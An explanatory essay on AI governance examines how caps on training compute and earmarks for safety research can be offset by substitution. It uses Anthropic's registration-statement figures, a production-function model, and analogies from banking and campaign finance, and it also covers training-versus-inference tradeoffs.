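# Whether limits on AI compute and earmarks for AI safety can be undone by substitution

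## Caps, earmarks and how AI companies divide their compute

Compute is the calculation that computer chips carry out. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) need a great deal of it to build and run their models, and the largest developers spend billions of dollars on it every quarter. Because advanced chips are scarce and easier to count than ideas or talent, a number of proposals for governing AI focus on compute. Some would limit how much compute a developer may use. Others would reserve part of it, or part of the money that pays for it, for research on making AI safe. Either kind of rule covers only one resource or one use, so a developer can comply and still shift everything else in a way that cancels some of the intended effect.

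Suppose a company has 100 units of compute. It uses 60 for capability research, which is work that makes AI models more capable, 10 for safety research, and 30 to run its models for customers. A government then orders it to use at least 20 for safety research. The order doesn't specify where the extra 10 units must come from, so the company can openly take them from the 30 it uses for customers without breaking the order. Whoever drafted the order probably expected them to come from capability research. Safety research doubles, which is worthwhile, but capability research continues at the same pace.

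Buying more compute is another way to comply, and it spares the customers too:

| Use | Before the order | Extra units from capability research | Extra units from customers | Extra units bought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | 30 | 30 | 20 | 30 |
| Capability research | 60 | 50 | 60 | 60 |
| Safety research | 10 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Total | 100 | 100 | 100 | 110 |

The company can buy more chips only if someone has them to sell, and the cost depends on how the government words the order. If the order sets an amount, 20 units for safety research are enough. If it sets a share of 20 percent, 20 units out of 110 fall short, and the company has to keep buying until safety research has 22.5 units out of 112.5.

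### Terms

A *cap* is a maximum on how much of a resource a developer may use, such as a ban on any training run above 10^26 FLOP. A training run is the long calculation that produces a model, and one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. A *threshold* is a level of compute above which duties apply. For example, a developer may be allowed to exceed 10^26 FLOP but must then publish a safety plan. People often confuse the two, but a threshold does not forbid anything to a developer willing to do the extra work.

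An *earmark* is money or compute reserved for a stated purpose, such as 1,000 chips that a company sets aside for its safety team. A *floor* is an earmark that sets a required minimum, like the 20 units in the government's order.

A rule is *binding* if it forces the developer to choose differently than it would have without the rule. A floor of 8 units would not bind the company above, which already spends 10.

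*Substitution* means using more of an unrestricted resource in place of a restricted one. A developer under a cap on training compute might hire more researchers to try to get a better model out of the same run. Money and compute are also *fungible*, meaning that a unit given for one purpose frees another unit for any purpose. If a foundation gives a company 5 units for safety research, the company can cut its own contribution from 10 units to 5 and put the freed units into training. The foundation's gift has then in effect gone to training.

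*Displacement* is the fraction of a rule's intended effect that is cancelled by changes outside the rule. It equals 1 minus the ratio of the achieved effect to the intended one. If the government wanted an earmark to take 10 units of compute from capability research and only 6 came from there, displacement is 1 − 6/10, or 40 percent. If all 10 came from compute that had been serving customers, displacement is 100 percent. Both figures assume that the government's aim was to slow capability research. If it only wanted more safety research, displacement is zero in both cases, because safety research gained all 10 units. Much of the disagreement over whether earmarks "work" probably arises because people have different aims in mind.

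### What the compute is for

Laws and proposals mention training more than any other use of compute. Researchers learn which designs and data deserve a full training run from experiments, which include small trial runs and larger ones they abandon. Safety research includes testing models for dangerous behaviour, studying their inner workings and trying out methods of control, and it involves both training and running models. Serving customers means running a finished model, which is called inference, and each answer uses a little compute. Companies also run their models internally to write code, produce data for the next model or help with research.

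These uses are hard to separate clearly. When an employee asks a model to fix training code, the chips do the same kind of work as when a customer asks it to fix a website. The requests differ only in their purpose, which a meter on the chip does not record.

The same chips can often do several of these jobs. In its announcement of a deal with Google and Broadcom, Anthropic (2026), the developer of the Claude models, wrote that it trains and runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs and Nvidia's GPUs, and matches each job to the hardware that suits it. Chips can also switch jobs within a day. Albergotti (2025) reported in *AWS’ mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic’s Claude* that Claude runs on a million Trainium 2 processors in Project Rainier, a group of Amazon data centres. Most of those chips do inference, but Anthropic uses some of them for training in the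 evening and pauses those runs during the day, when customer demand is higher.

There are limits to this. In a large training run thousands of chips advance in step, so slow ones hold up fast ones. Tom's Hardware described this problem at Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis that Elon Musk's company xAI built with three generations of chips. In a mixed cluster, engineers also have to tune the software for each generation. xAI moved its main training work to the newer Colossus 2, according to a report by the financial firm Mirae Asset cited by Tom's Hardware. Anthropic then took over Colossus 1 and uses it for inference. The Decoder's *How Anthropic's 80x growth blew past its own infrastructure* (2026) puts the site's capacity at more than 300 megawatts, with roughly 220,000 Nvidia GPUs.

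So a cluster that can train a frontier model can usually also serve customers, but the reverse is less certain. The company with 100 units could probably still move chips from serving customers to safety research, since much of that research consists of running existing models or training small ones.

### Anthropic's accounts

The best public evidence on how a developer divides its compute comes from Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document that a company files with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before it sells shares to the public. Anthropic filed it on 26 October 2026. Its compute and infrastructure expenses for the first half of 2026 came to $8.945 billion, against $2.33 billion a year earlier, as NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Boasts $16B In H1 Sales Despite $80.7B Net Loss* (2026) reported from the filing. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows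 most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) combined the totals with other lines in the accounts to estimate the split:

| Use | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 | Share in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serving paying customers, at most | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion | 27% |
| Free access to Claude, at most | $0.12 billion | $0.64 billion | 7% |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | $1.20 billion | $5.93 billion | 66% |
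| All compute and infrastructure | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion | 100% |

The 27 percent is an upper limit, because it counts as compute everything that Anthropic books as the cost of serving customers. The figures are also shares of spending, not of chips. The bottom category combines nearly everything a regulator would want to separate: final training runs, experiments, safety research and the company's own use of Claude. Setting a minimum share for safety research would require a separate line for it, which these figures don't include.

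Anthropic calls its compute "a single, shared resource across all workloads", and Tom's Hardware notes that the company does not disclose how it decides the split. The table shows how quickly the split can change. The ceiling on the paying customers' share fell 17 points in a year, from 44 percent in the first half of 2025. Half-yearly spending grew by $6.6 billion over the same period, with about $4.7 billion of the increase going to training, research and internal use, and about $1.4 billion to paying customers.

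Those customers complained of usage limits and outages in the spring of 2026 because there was not enough compute to go round, The Decoder reported. Anthropic may be protecting research and letting customers wait. That would fit the commentator thezvi's reading of the filing, which is that the core of Anthropic's business plan is to have AI speed up the building of better AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails at this. But the shortage could also be a forecasting error. Anthropic buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, and it had planned for roughly tenfold growth in 2026 when demand was heading for eightyfold. Serving also became cheaper per task, so the spending on customers understates how much more service they received. The accounts do not show which of these explanations matters more.

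### Who would give up the compute

A floor might require Anthropic to find another $0.9 billion for safety research in half a year, about a tenth of its compute spending. Taking all of it from training, research and internal use would shrink that category by about 15 percent, while taking it from paying customers would cut spending on serving them by about 38 percent. Ending free access would cover at most $0.64 billion, and taking the rest from paying customers would cut spending on serving them by about a tenth.

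Taking compute from paying customers to meet a safety floor looks expensive. Anthropic earned $16.3 billion on $2.4 billion of serving costs, or nearly $7 of revenue for each dollar. If revenue fell in proportion, moving $0.9 billion of compute away from customers would cost about $6 billion in sales. The real loss would be smaller, since a company with more demand than chips can raise prices or turn away its least profitable business first. But it would still hurt the company, so a safety floor can't be assumed to come out of customers' compute with little effect on revenue.

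Buying more compute seems likelier, at least in part. Anthropic's compute bill for the third quarter of 2026 was $9.9 billion, more than for the whole first half, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026). About $5 billion of capacity came through short-term commitments. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reported that Anthropic blamed this capacity for most of a $567 million operating loss, since it "currently costs significantly more" than capacity under multi-year contracts. Even so, $0.9 billion is less than a fifth of what the company rented that way in three months, so it does not have to choose between compute for its customers and compute for its research.

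Customers would still be somewhat affected. As long as demand exceeds supply, each rented chip used for safety research could have served someone willing to pay. So a moderate floor at Anthropic would most likely hurt its free users, would-be customers and shareholders, and would be less likely to hurt capability research. This is a guess based on half a year of one company's accounts, and it would change if short-term compute were no longer available to rent or if the floor were several times larger.

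Long contracts also matter for caps. In November Anthropic put its total purchase and lease commitments at about $895 billion. Its agreements with Google and Amazon, worth at least $114.5 billion and $110 billion, require it to pay the minimum whether or not it uses the capacity. If a government capped one use of those chips, Anthropic would still have to pay for them, so it would have an obvious reason to use the idle ones for something else.

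If a government sets a minimum as a fixed amount, that minimum also becomes a smaller share of the total as the total grows. Twenty percent of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2025 was about $0.47 billion. A year later, the same amount was 5 percent of its compute spending.

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, has published no comparable account, so outsiders can only estimate how it divides its compute. It filed its own registration papers confidentially, and Tom's Hardware reports that its chief executive, Sam Altman, has ruled out a listing this year. There is little reason to assume that Anthropic's proportions apply to OpenAI, which has a far larger consumer business and free users who use compute without paying for it.

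### Which of these rules exist

The compute figures in current AI laws are thresholds that trigger duties for developers. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk once its training has taken more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must then evaluate the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. California's 2025 law on frontier models starts at 10^26 FLOP and requires large developers to publish how they handle catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents. Neither law forbids larger training runs, so a developer could train a model with 10^27 FLOP and comply with both if it carried out these duties.

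A threshold can still change what developers do, because some will keep a training run just below it to avoid the duties. But a developer will exceed the threshold if the duties are a small burden compared with the value of a better model.

True caps on training compute and mandatory floors for safety research or customers were still only proposals in October 2026. Earmarks for safety have existed as voluntary promises by companies. The best known is OpenAI's 2023 pledge of 20 percent.

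Anthropic has a legal duty that resembles an earmark but does not specify how much compute safety research must receive. It is a public benefit corporation under Delaware law, and its registration statement describes an obligation to balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of the people its conduct affects and against a stated purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI. Anthropic could satisfy that obligation whether safety research received 1 percent of its compute in a year or 20 percent.

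## When substitution can undo a cap

A cap on compute slows AI research only to the extent that the developer can't make up for the missing compute. The most obvious substitute is research labour. The developer can hire more researchers, or better ones, who plan their experiments well enough to run fewer. In the standard economic formula for substitution, the same cap can slow research temporarily or limit it permanently, depending largely on one number that measures how easily labour can replace compute.

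### Compute and labour in one formula

Economists call the formula a production function, because it gives the output that a producer gets from its inputs:

Y = [aK^r + (1 − a)L^r]^(1/r)

Y is research output, the progress a developer makes in a year. K is the compute it uses for research, and L is research labour. The weight a, between 0 and 1, sets how much compute matters relative to labour. At 0.5 they matter equally. The exponent r determines the elasticity of substitution, s, through s = 1/(1 − r).

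The elasticity, s, measures how readily a developer changes its mix of inputs. If researchers become 1 percent more expensive relative to compute, a developer looking for the cheapest mix raises its ratio of compute to labour by s percent. Compute and labour replace each other readily when s is above 1, but when it is below 1, a shortage of one limits what more of the other can achieve. If s were 0, research would need the two in fixed proportions, and extra researchers would achieve nothing without extra compute. When s is exactly 1, r is 0 and the formula doesn't work as written, but its limit as r approaches 0 is Y = K^a × L^(1 − a).

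Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, apply this function to AI research and explain why the elasticity could be above or below 1. Researchers can substitute labour for compute by choosing experiments more carefully or using small ones to improve large ones. But at some point ideas have to be tested in large experiments, which more thinking can't replace. Whitfill and Wu's estimates, from 27 yearly observations of four AI companies, range from roughly zero to 2.58 depending on how they set up the model.

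### A 90 percent cut in compute

Suppose that a is 0.5 and that compute and labour both start at 1, so output is also 1. A cap then cuts compute to 0.1.

At s = 2, r is 0.5, so raising a number to the power r means taking its square root. The square root of 0.1 is 0.316, and half of that is 0.158. Labour is still 1 and contributes 0.5, for a total of 0.658. Raising this to the power 1/r, or 2, gives about 0.43.

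At s = 0.5, r is −1, so the formula works with reciprocals. Compute contributes half of 1/0.1, which is 5, and labour contributes 0.5. Output is 1/5.5, or about 0.18. Hiring more researchers reduces the 0.5 but doesn't change the 5, so output can never exceed 1/5, or 0.2.

| Elasticity | Output, same labour | Output, twice the labour | Labour needed to restore output to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.43 | 0.75 | 2.8 times |
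| 1 | 0.32 | 0.45 | 10 times |
| 0.5 | 0.18 | 0.19 | No amount is enough |

If the developer keeps the same labour, it loses more than half its output in every row. The rows differ far more in what it can do to recover that output.

The depth of the cut also matters, because a mild cap may not hold even if labour is a poor replacement for compute. At s = 0.5, and with these weights, output can never exceed twice the amount of compute, so a cap of 0.1 holds output below 0.2. A cap of 0.6 allows output of up to 1.2, and the developer can get back to 1 by tripling its labour.

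Whitfill and Wu count both people and AI models that do research as labour. Few people can do this work, so a developer would probably struggle to get ten times the labour by hiring alone. A developer with such models could add labour much faster, although the models would need compute of their own to run.

### The displacement rate

To calculate displacement for a cap, one needs to know what would have happened if the developer had obeyed the cap and changed nothing else. The displacement rate is then:

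(actual output − output without adjustment) / (output before the cap − output without adjustment)

If the developer doubles its labour at s = 2, output rises from 0.43 to 0.75, and the rate is 0.32/0.57, or 56 percent. The same doubling gives a rate of 19 percent at s = 1 and 1 percent at s = 0.5.

The rate can exceed 100 percent if things end up worse than before the rule. It can also be negative if the developer responds to the cap by cutting labour as well.

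*Does Macro-Prudential Regulation Leak?* (Aiyar, Calomiris and Wieladek, 2014) measured a rate of this kind for British banks between 1998 and 2007. The UK regulator, the Financial Services Authority, set a separate capital requirement for each bank. This is the minimum capital, such as shareholders' money, that a bank must have relative to its assets, with riskier assets counting for more. When the regulator raised a bank's requirement, the bank lent less. British branches of foreign banks answered to regulators in their home countries, so they could take over some of the borrowers.

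For each percentage point that the requirements took off the regulated banks' lending growth, the branches' lending growth rose by about 3 points. The average branch lent £630 million a quarter, against £9.5 billion for the average regulated bank, but there were 173 branches and only 104 regulated banks. Multiplying 3 by 0.63/9.5 and by 173/104 gives a displacement rate of about 33 percent.

Aiyar and colleagues consider this figure a lower bound, because borrowers could also turn to lenders abroad or sell bonds. They warn against applying it to other countries or later years. Other regulated banks did not noticeably replace the lost lending. Their capital requirements averaged 11 percent, while the foreign branches' home countries typically required 8 percent, so the branches could take on the extra lending more cheaply.

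### When a cap holds

Substitution can undo a cap only if the cap binds, but a cap can bind a developer that stays below the limit. Banks usually hold more capital than the minimum, and Aiyar and colleagues still count a requirement as binding if banks adjust when it changes. Similarly, if a developer keeps its training runs at 80 percent of the cap to avoid exceeding it, but would train larger models under a higher cap, then the cap is binding.

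For a cap to hold, the substitutes also have to be poor, scarce or slow to build. How poor they must be depends on how large a part the restricted input plays in production. *The Power of Substitution* (Moll, Schularick and Zachmann, 2023) shows this with the natural gas that Germany used to buy from Russia. If nothing could replace gas, a 20 percent cut in supply would reduce output by 20 percent. With an elasticity of substitution of only 0.05, the loss falls to 2.7 percent. A little substitution prevents most of the loss because gas is such a small share of German production.

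This doesn't carry over to compute. With the same 20 percent cut and elasticity of 0.05, but a weight of one half as in the research example, the loss is 17 percent. Compute is one of the largest costs of a leading AI developer, so a little flexibility would probably not prevent a large loss.

Russia, which had supplied 55 percent of Germany's gas, began cutting deliveries through the main pipeline in June 2022 and stopped them at the end of August. Germany bought more gas from other countries and cut its total gas use by about 20 percent. Chemical and glass production fell by up to 20 percent, but industry as a whole produced almost as much as before, partly because companies could import goods that take a lot of gas to make. The economy shrank by 0.4 percent in one quarter and 0.1 percent in the next. Moll and colleagues were defending their own forecast of a "substantial but manageable"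 cost, but these numbers are hard to reconcile with rival forecasts of losses as high as 12 percent.

Hassan (2023) points out in *Discussion of The Power of Substitution* that such forecasts assume that price signals and incentives still work. If a government had kept gas artificially cheap for everyone, companies would have had less reason to look for alternatives. A production function describes how a developer could respond to a cap, but the developer still needs a reason to do so.

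That reason depends on what the lost research was worth. Suppose a unit of compute and a unit of labour each cost 1, so that before the cap the developer paid 2 for its output of 1. At s = 1, it would need 10 units of labour to restore that output, and another unit of labour would then add only 0.05. Using that much labour is worthwhile only if a unit of output is worth at least 20, ten times what it used to cost. At s = 2, restoring the output is worthwhile once a unit is worth about 3.4.

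A developer whose research was barely worth its cost would instead cut labour to 0.1 as well, because its researchers would have too little compute to work with, and output would fall to 0.1. At s = 2 the displacement rate is then about minus 59 percent, so the cap reduces research by more than its direct effect. Leading AI developers are probably far from this case, because a company that expects to lose to its rivals if its research slows will pay far more than the old price to keep going.

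### Cost and time

At s = 2, the developer can restore its research output by buying 0.1 units of compute and 2.8 units of labour, which raises its bill from 2 to about 2.9, or 47 percent. At s = 1, the bill would be about 10.1, five times the original. A cap can therefore be very expensive for a developer and do little to slow its research. If developers complain about the cost of a cap, the cap is binding, but their complaints are weak evidence that it is slowing research.

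Substitution also tends to grow over time. When a cap takes effect, the developer has only its existing researchers, who have planned their work around plentiful compute. Over the following months it can hire more people, build tools that make them more productive and reorganise its research around fewer experiments. The elasticity of substitution may also rise as researchers learn which experiments they can do without.

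The debate about German gas shows that it is easy to exaggerate how much time substitution requires. Sceptics argued that Germany coped only because it had kept filling its gas storage from April to August 2022. Moll and colleagues calculated that if Russian gas had stopped at the end of March, Germany would still have got through the winter with the same consumption, ending it with storage about 25 percent full instead of 65 percent.

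### The boundary problem

Financial regulators have long dealt with substitution. In *The Boundary Problem in Financial Regulation*, Goodhart (2008) argued that any rule that "actually bites" puts the firms it covers at a disadvantage to those just outside it, so business moves outside. This is a side effect of regulation that works, since a rule that had no effect on profits would not cause business to move.

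*The fundamental principles of financial regulation* (2009), a report by Goodhart and four colleagues, illustrates this with "narrow banks", which may hold only safe assets that are easy to sell. Those assets earn little, so narrow banks can't pay much interest or offer overdrafts. In good years, customers prefer ordinary banks, which grow faster and provide most of the credit. In a panic, the boundary between the two kinds of bank makes the crisis worse, because customers rush back to the narrow banks and the ordinary banks have to sell assets in a hurry to pay them.

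Regulated firms can also move business across the boundary themselves. Before the financial crisis, banks set up separate companies, known as conduits and structured investment vehicles, to do business that regulation made less profitable inside the bank. When market conditions worsened in 2007, much of the risk came back to the banks. *The fundamental principles of financial regulation* calls it surprising that many supervisors had not foreseen this. It advises them to study how firms try to avoid each new rule, and adds that if firms aren't trying to avoid a rule, it may be ineffective.

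As with earmarks, whether it matters that business moves elsewhere depends on what the rule is for. Foreign banks financed Canary Wharf, a huge office development in London, and British regulators were relieved that British banks had not. They wanted to keep their own banks safe and did not mind if someone else took the risk. The result was worse in the early 1970s, when "fringe banks" that escaped the controls on ordinary banks did much of Britain's property lending. The property market collapsed in autumn 1973, and the fringe banks collapsed with it. The Bank of England felt it had to organise a rescue of the better ones, and in 1979 Parliament extended regulation to all banks.

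Whether substitution undoes a national cap on AI compute depends on the government's goal. If the government worries about accidents at a particular company, it may not mind much if the research moves to a developer in another country. If it wants to slow the technology down everywhere, research that moves abroad counts fully as displacement.

Regulating everyone would remove the boundary, but Goodhart and his colleagues don't think a market economy can control all of finance. They recommend putting the boundary where few customers are likely to cross it. Sometimes a government can make crossing less attractive. A limit on mortgage size, for example, is easy to avoid with a second mortgage or a foreign lender. Several European countries discourage this by letting a lender repossess a home only if it holds the first mortgage in a domestic register. Other lenders would have no claim on the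 home, so they are much less willing to lend.

### The hydraulics of campaign money

Issacharoff and Karlan (1999), in *The Hydraulics of Campaign Finance Reform*, are more pessimistic about limits on money in American elections. They call their account "hydraulic" because political money, like water, "has to go somewhere", and because it is part of a larger system that must be understood as a whole.

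In the 1976 case *Buckley v. Valeo*, the US Supreme Court allowed limits on how much people give to a candidate but struck down limits on how much candidates and independent groups spend. Candidates still wanted as much money as before, but each donor could give them only a little. Donors who wanted to do more could pay for their own advertisements, known as independent expenditures. Issacharoff and Karlan expect each further limit to move the money further from candidates, first to the parties and then to outside groups.

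Most donors would rather give to a candidate than spend independently. A contribution may win the goodwill of a future office-holder, whereas an independent advertisement can annoy even the candidate it supports, who has no control over it. Donors still used this poor substitute when they had little choice. Issacharoff and Karlan cite research finding that independent spending in Wisconsin rose dramatically after contribution limits took effect there in 1994.

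This shows which way the money went but not how much of it. If all the money has to go somewhere else in politics, the displacement rate is 100 percent, and the article has no measurement to support that. One of its own examples suggests a lower rate. Minnesota had strict spending limits and publicly funded debates, and its election for governor saw no independent spending. Jesse Ventura, a former professional wrestler from a small party, won. Issacharoff and Karlan suspect that well-funded groups will conclude that they should spend independently next time. That prediction may be right, but it depends on donors continuing to believe that their money changes results.

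Their more worrying argument is that a limit could make elections less accountable by moving money from candidates to groups that campaign on a single issue. Candidates and parties need broad support, so they have to take positions on many issues and compromise. Single-issue groups don't, and voters may not know who funds them. If elections did become less accountable, displacement would exceed 100 percent. The same could happen with compute if a cap moved research from a developer that publishes its safety tests to one that publishes nothing.

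### What a leaking limit can still do

Goodhart and his colleagues reject the conclusion that regulation with a boundary problem is a waste of time. In the British case, up to two thirds of the intended cut in lending remained despite the growth of the foreign branches. A limit that can be partly avoided also makes the restricted activity more expensive. A rich developer may be able to pay 47 percent more for the same research, but a poorer one may have to do less research.

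A limit can also delay a developer that eventually undoes it completely. Suppose that in the example with s = 2 the developer needs two years to raise its labour steadily from 1 to 2.8. Its output falls to 0.43 at first and climbs back to 1 by the end. Over the two years it does as much research as it would have done in about 1.44 years at the old pace, which leaves it nearly seven months behind. The displacement rate is zero on the first day, 100 percent on the last and about 51 percent over the whole period. Anyone who looked only at the last day would miss the delay and conclude that the cap had failed.

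Those months are valuable if someone uses them, for instance to finish safety research that would otherwise have come too late. If nobody does, the cap has mainly made research more expensive.

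## Moving compute from counted training to uncounted uses

The calculations so far are for a cap that reduces all the compute a developer uses for research. Most actual proposals limit only the FLOP used in a single training run and let the developer keep all its chips. Under a cap of 10^25 FLOP per run, a developer that had planned one run of 10^26 can use the same total compute for ten runs of 10^25, or do one run of 10^25 and use the other 90 percent for work other than training runs.

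The Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has proposed a true cap as part of an international agreement to halt the development of superintelligence. According to *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026), the agreement would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP and post-training, the refinement that follows the main run, above 10^23 FLOP.

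Which uses of compute go uncounted depends on how the rule is worded. The EU's AI Act adds up the compute for everything meant to make a model more capable before its release, including fine-tuning (further training on selected data) and generating training data. President Biden's 2023 executive order, since rescinded, set a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) point out in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* that the order did not specify whether fine-tuning counted. Neither rule counted inference after release. Both rules set thresholds, but anyone drafting a cap would also have to decide which uses of compute to count.

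### Longer reasoning at inference

A model generates its answer in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Generating each token takes about 2 FLOP for every parameter, or adjustable number, in the model. A developer can use more compute on an answer by having the model write a long chain of reasoning first, or by having it make many attempts and keeping the best one.

If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A model that solves a problem 1 percent of the time therefore has a 63 percent chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts. Someone still has to pick out the right attempt, which is easy if a computer can run the program or check the proof, but hard for a task such as writing a business plan.

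Researchers usually state the exchange rate between training and inference in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that 2 to 3 orders of magnitude more inference per request usually saves about 2 orders of training. In mathematics and coding, 5 to 6 orders of inference save 3 to 4 of training. They took these rates from Villalobos and Atkinson (2023), in *Trading off compute in training and inference*, a study for the research organisation Epoch AI, which tied them more closely to the kind of task:

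| Task | Increase in inference per query | Reduction in training |
|---|---|---|
| Most language tasks | 10 to 100 times | about 10 times |
| Tasks that need step-by-step reasoning or split into easier parts | 100 to 1,000 times | about 100 times |
| Coding problems and formal proofs with cheap checking | 100,000 to 1 million times | 1,000 to 10,000 times |

So the original study expected the later paper's "usual" rate only for tasks with several steps. The top of the range for coding and mathematics also looks high. In Villalobos and Atkinson's summary of techniques, repeated attempts save at most 3 orders of magnitude of training compute in exchange for 6 more orders of inference compute, when checking the answers takes little compute. When checking takes a lot of compute, they save at most 1 order in exchange for 1.45.

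These estimates predate reasoning models, which are trained to use long chains of reasoning. OpenAI released the first one in late 2024. Ruiloba Portilla made a newer estimate from public test results. To score 70 percent on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, models trained with about 10^25 FLOP needed 111,300 inference tokens, while models trained with about 10^24 FLOP needed 1.6 million. Ruiloba Portilla puts the difference at 1.4 orders of magnitude, although 1.6 million is only 14 times 111,300, or about 1.2 orders of magnitude. Either figure fits the older estimate that 1 to 2 orders of magnitude more inference compute can make up for 1 order of magnitude less training compute.

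But tokens are an imperfect measure of compute. A smaller training run usually produces a smaller model, which uses less compute per token. If the models with a tenth of the training had about a third of the parameters, as the standard recipe for training would imply, then 14 times the tokens would require less than 5 times the compute. The exchange may therefore take less inference compute than 1.4 orders of magnitude suggests. The data are also limited. Developers of closed models rarely disclose their training compute, so most of those figures are estimates, and there are few test results for any given combination of training and inference.

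In every period that Ruiloba Portilla examined, scores levelled off once models used more than a certain number of reasoning tokens. How much a model gains before then depends partly on its training. OpenAI released two open models, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, on the same day, and the larger one was trained with about nine times as much compute. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, the larger model gained about five times as much from extra tokens as the smaller one. The smaller model gained more on tau2-bench, but the larger one generally had the advantage on harder tests.

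Training and inference are therefore partly complements, since more of one makes the other more useful. Two simplified theoretical models also suggest this. In *Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail* (2026), extra training raises the return on later inference until that return levels off. In *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), extra inference beats extra training if the checker is good and the task is easy, but the advantage shrinks as the task gets harder, so a developer would have more difficulty replacing training with inference on the hardest problems.

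A developer can also prepare for heavy inference without adding to its counted FLOP. Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter for each token of text. The standard recipe, named after DeepMind's Chinchilla model, uses about 20 tokens per parameter, so a run of 10^24 FLOP produces a model with about 91 billion parameters. If the developer halves the parameters and doubles the text, training still takes 10^24 FLOP, but each attempt at a problem takes half as much compute.

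*Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (Roberts, Cho and colleagues, 2026) found that this trade is worthwhile when a model will make many attempts at each problem. Compared with the Chinchilla recipe, the best models for a fixed inference budget were much smaller and trained on much more text. The models tested all had fewer than 1 billion parameters and did simple tasks, so the size of the benefit for a leading developer is uncertain. Developers are moving in this direction anyway, because small models are cheaper to run. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that models shrink by about 42 percent a year relative to the Chinchilla recipe.

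### A hundredfold smaller run

Suppose a cap forces a developer to cut a training run from 10^26 to 10^24 FLOP. To keep its answers as good, the developer raises the compute for each query from 10^15 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP. This 300-fold increase is about 2.5 orders of magnitude, which is in the middle of Pistillo and Villalobos's range for offsetting a 100-fold cut in training compute.

The smaller training run saves 9.9 × 10^25 FLOP, but each query uses an extra 2.99 × 10^17 FLOP. After about 330 million queries, the developer has used more compute in total than it would have with the larger run.

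A service that answers 100 million queries a day would reach that point in just over three days, while a company whose researchers send 100,000 such queries a day would take about nine years. The exchange therefore suits valuable, low-volume uses, such as research inside the company, much better than a mass service.

A capped developer might continue past the break-even point because the cap rules out the larger training run. It would still run short of chips, since the same chips could answer only one query for every 300 they answered before. Pistillo and Villalobos think this is one reason the loophole may matter less than expected. Villalobos and Atkinson thought companies would keep the most capable, inference-heavy versions of their models for themselves and a few customers, and might use them to speed up their own AI research.

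That forecast has held up only in part, because companies now sell long reasoning to the public. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) reports that OpenAI was charging ten times as much for access to the versions that use the most inference. Supply is also growing. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reported in November 2026 that capacity for agentic inference, in which models carry out tasks with little supervision, had grown 4.6 times in a year, while compute capacity had grown 2.6 times. If that continues, more customers will be able to afford long reasoning, but a 300-fold increase per query is still much larger than one year's growth in capacity.

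Displacement under such a cap would be high for the company's own researchers and low for the public. The cap would give little protection to a government that fears what a small team could do with a very capable model. It would work better for one that wants to slow the spread of AI through the economy.

### Reinforcement learning after the main run

Developers first train a model to predict text. This stage, called pre-training, has usually taken most of the compute. For reasoning models, they then add a lot of reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training reinforces whatever led to good answers. A cap on pre-training alone would not cover the reinforcement learning.

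Reinforcement learning can add a lot of capability. Researchers from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind compared OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1, a reasoning model that OpenAI probably built from it with less than 10 percent more training compute. The score rose from 48 to 77 percent on GPQA Diamond and from 50 to 95 percent on a set of hard mathematics problems. Reinforcement learning accounts for only part of the gain, because o1 also reasons for longer at inference. DeepSeek's R1-Zero isolates the effect of reinforcement learning better, because its scores come from the start and a later stage of the same training. Its score on a mathematics competition rose from 10 to 71 percent, with reinforcement learning that used a fifth as much compute as pre-training.

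These returns may not last. xAI reportedly used about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training on Grok 4, roughly 10^26 FLOP. Ord sees no significant performance improvement from this, though he calls the evidence inconclusive. Reinforcement learning also needs a strong pre-trained model to start from and many problems whose answers can serve as feedback. It was easy to expand while it used a small share of training compute. Once it uses as much as pre-training, increasing it tenfold requires extra compute equal to several times the entire training budget.

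### GPT-5 and the compute for experiments

OpenAI has already shown that a developer can shrink its main run and still release a better model. It probably used less training compute for GPT-5, released in August 2025, than for GPT-4.5, its immediate predecessor. This estimate comes from Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Earlier GPT models had always used more compute than the one before. Had the old trend continued, GPT-5 would have needed 10^27 FLOP for pre-training alone, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*

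OpenAI's reasons were commercial. Epoch AI estimates that the new reinforcement learning methods could cut the pre-training needed for a given performance to roughly a tenth. As an illustration, it suggests that a developer could spend $20 million on pre-training instead of $200 million, while still spending $2 million on post-training. OpenAI could have applied the same methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but that would have meant more experiments, training problems and time, when Anthropic's models were already beating OpenAI's at coding and customers had been expecting a GPT-5 since 2023. A developer under a compute cap could make the same choice, and avoiding the cap would give it another reason to do so.

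Meanwhile, OpenAI's spending on compute for research and development grew from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. These rough figures, based on press reports, suggest that a regulator watching only the final training run would have seen a decline while spending on the compute behind it nearly doubled.

In 2024, most of OpenAI's compute went to experiments rather than final training runs or inference, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*. A cap on single runs doesn't limit experiments smaller than the cap. The 9.9 × 10^25 FLOP freed in the earlier example would be enough for 9,900 experiments of 10^22 FLOP each.

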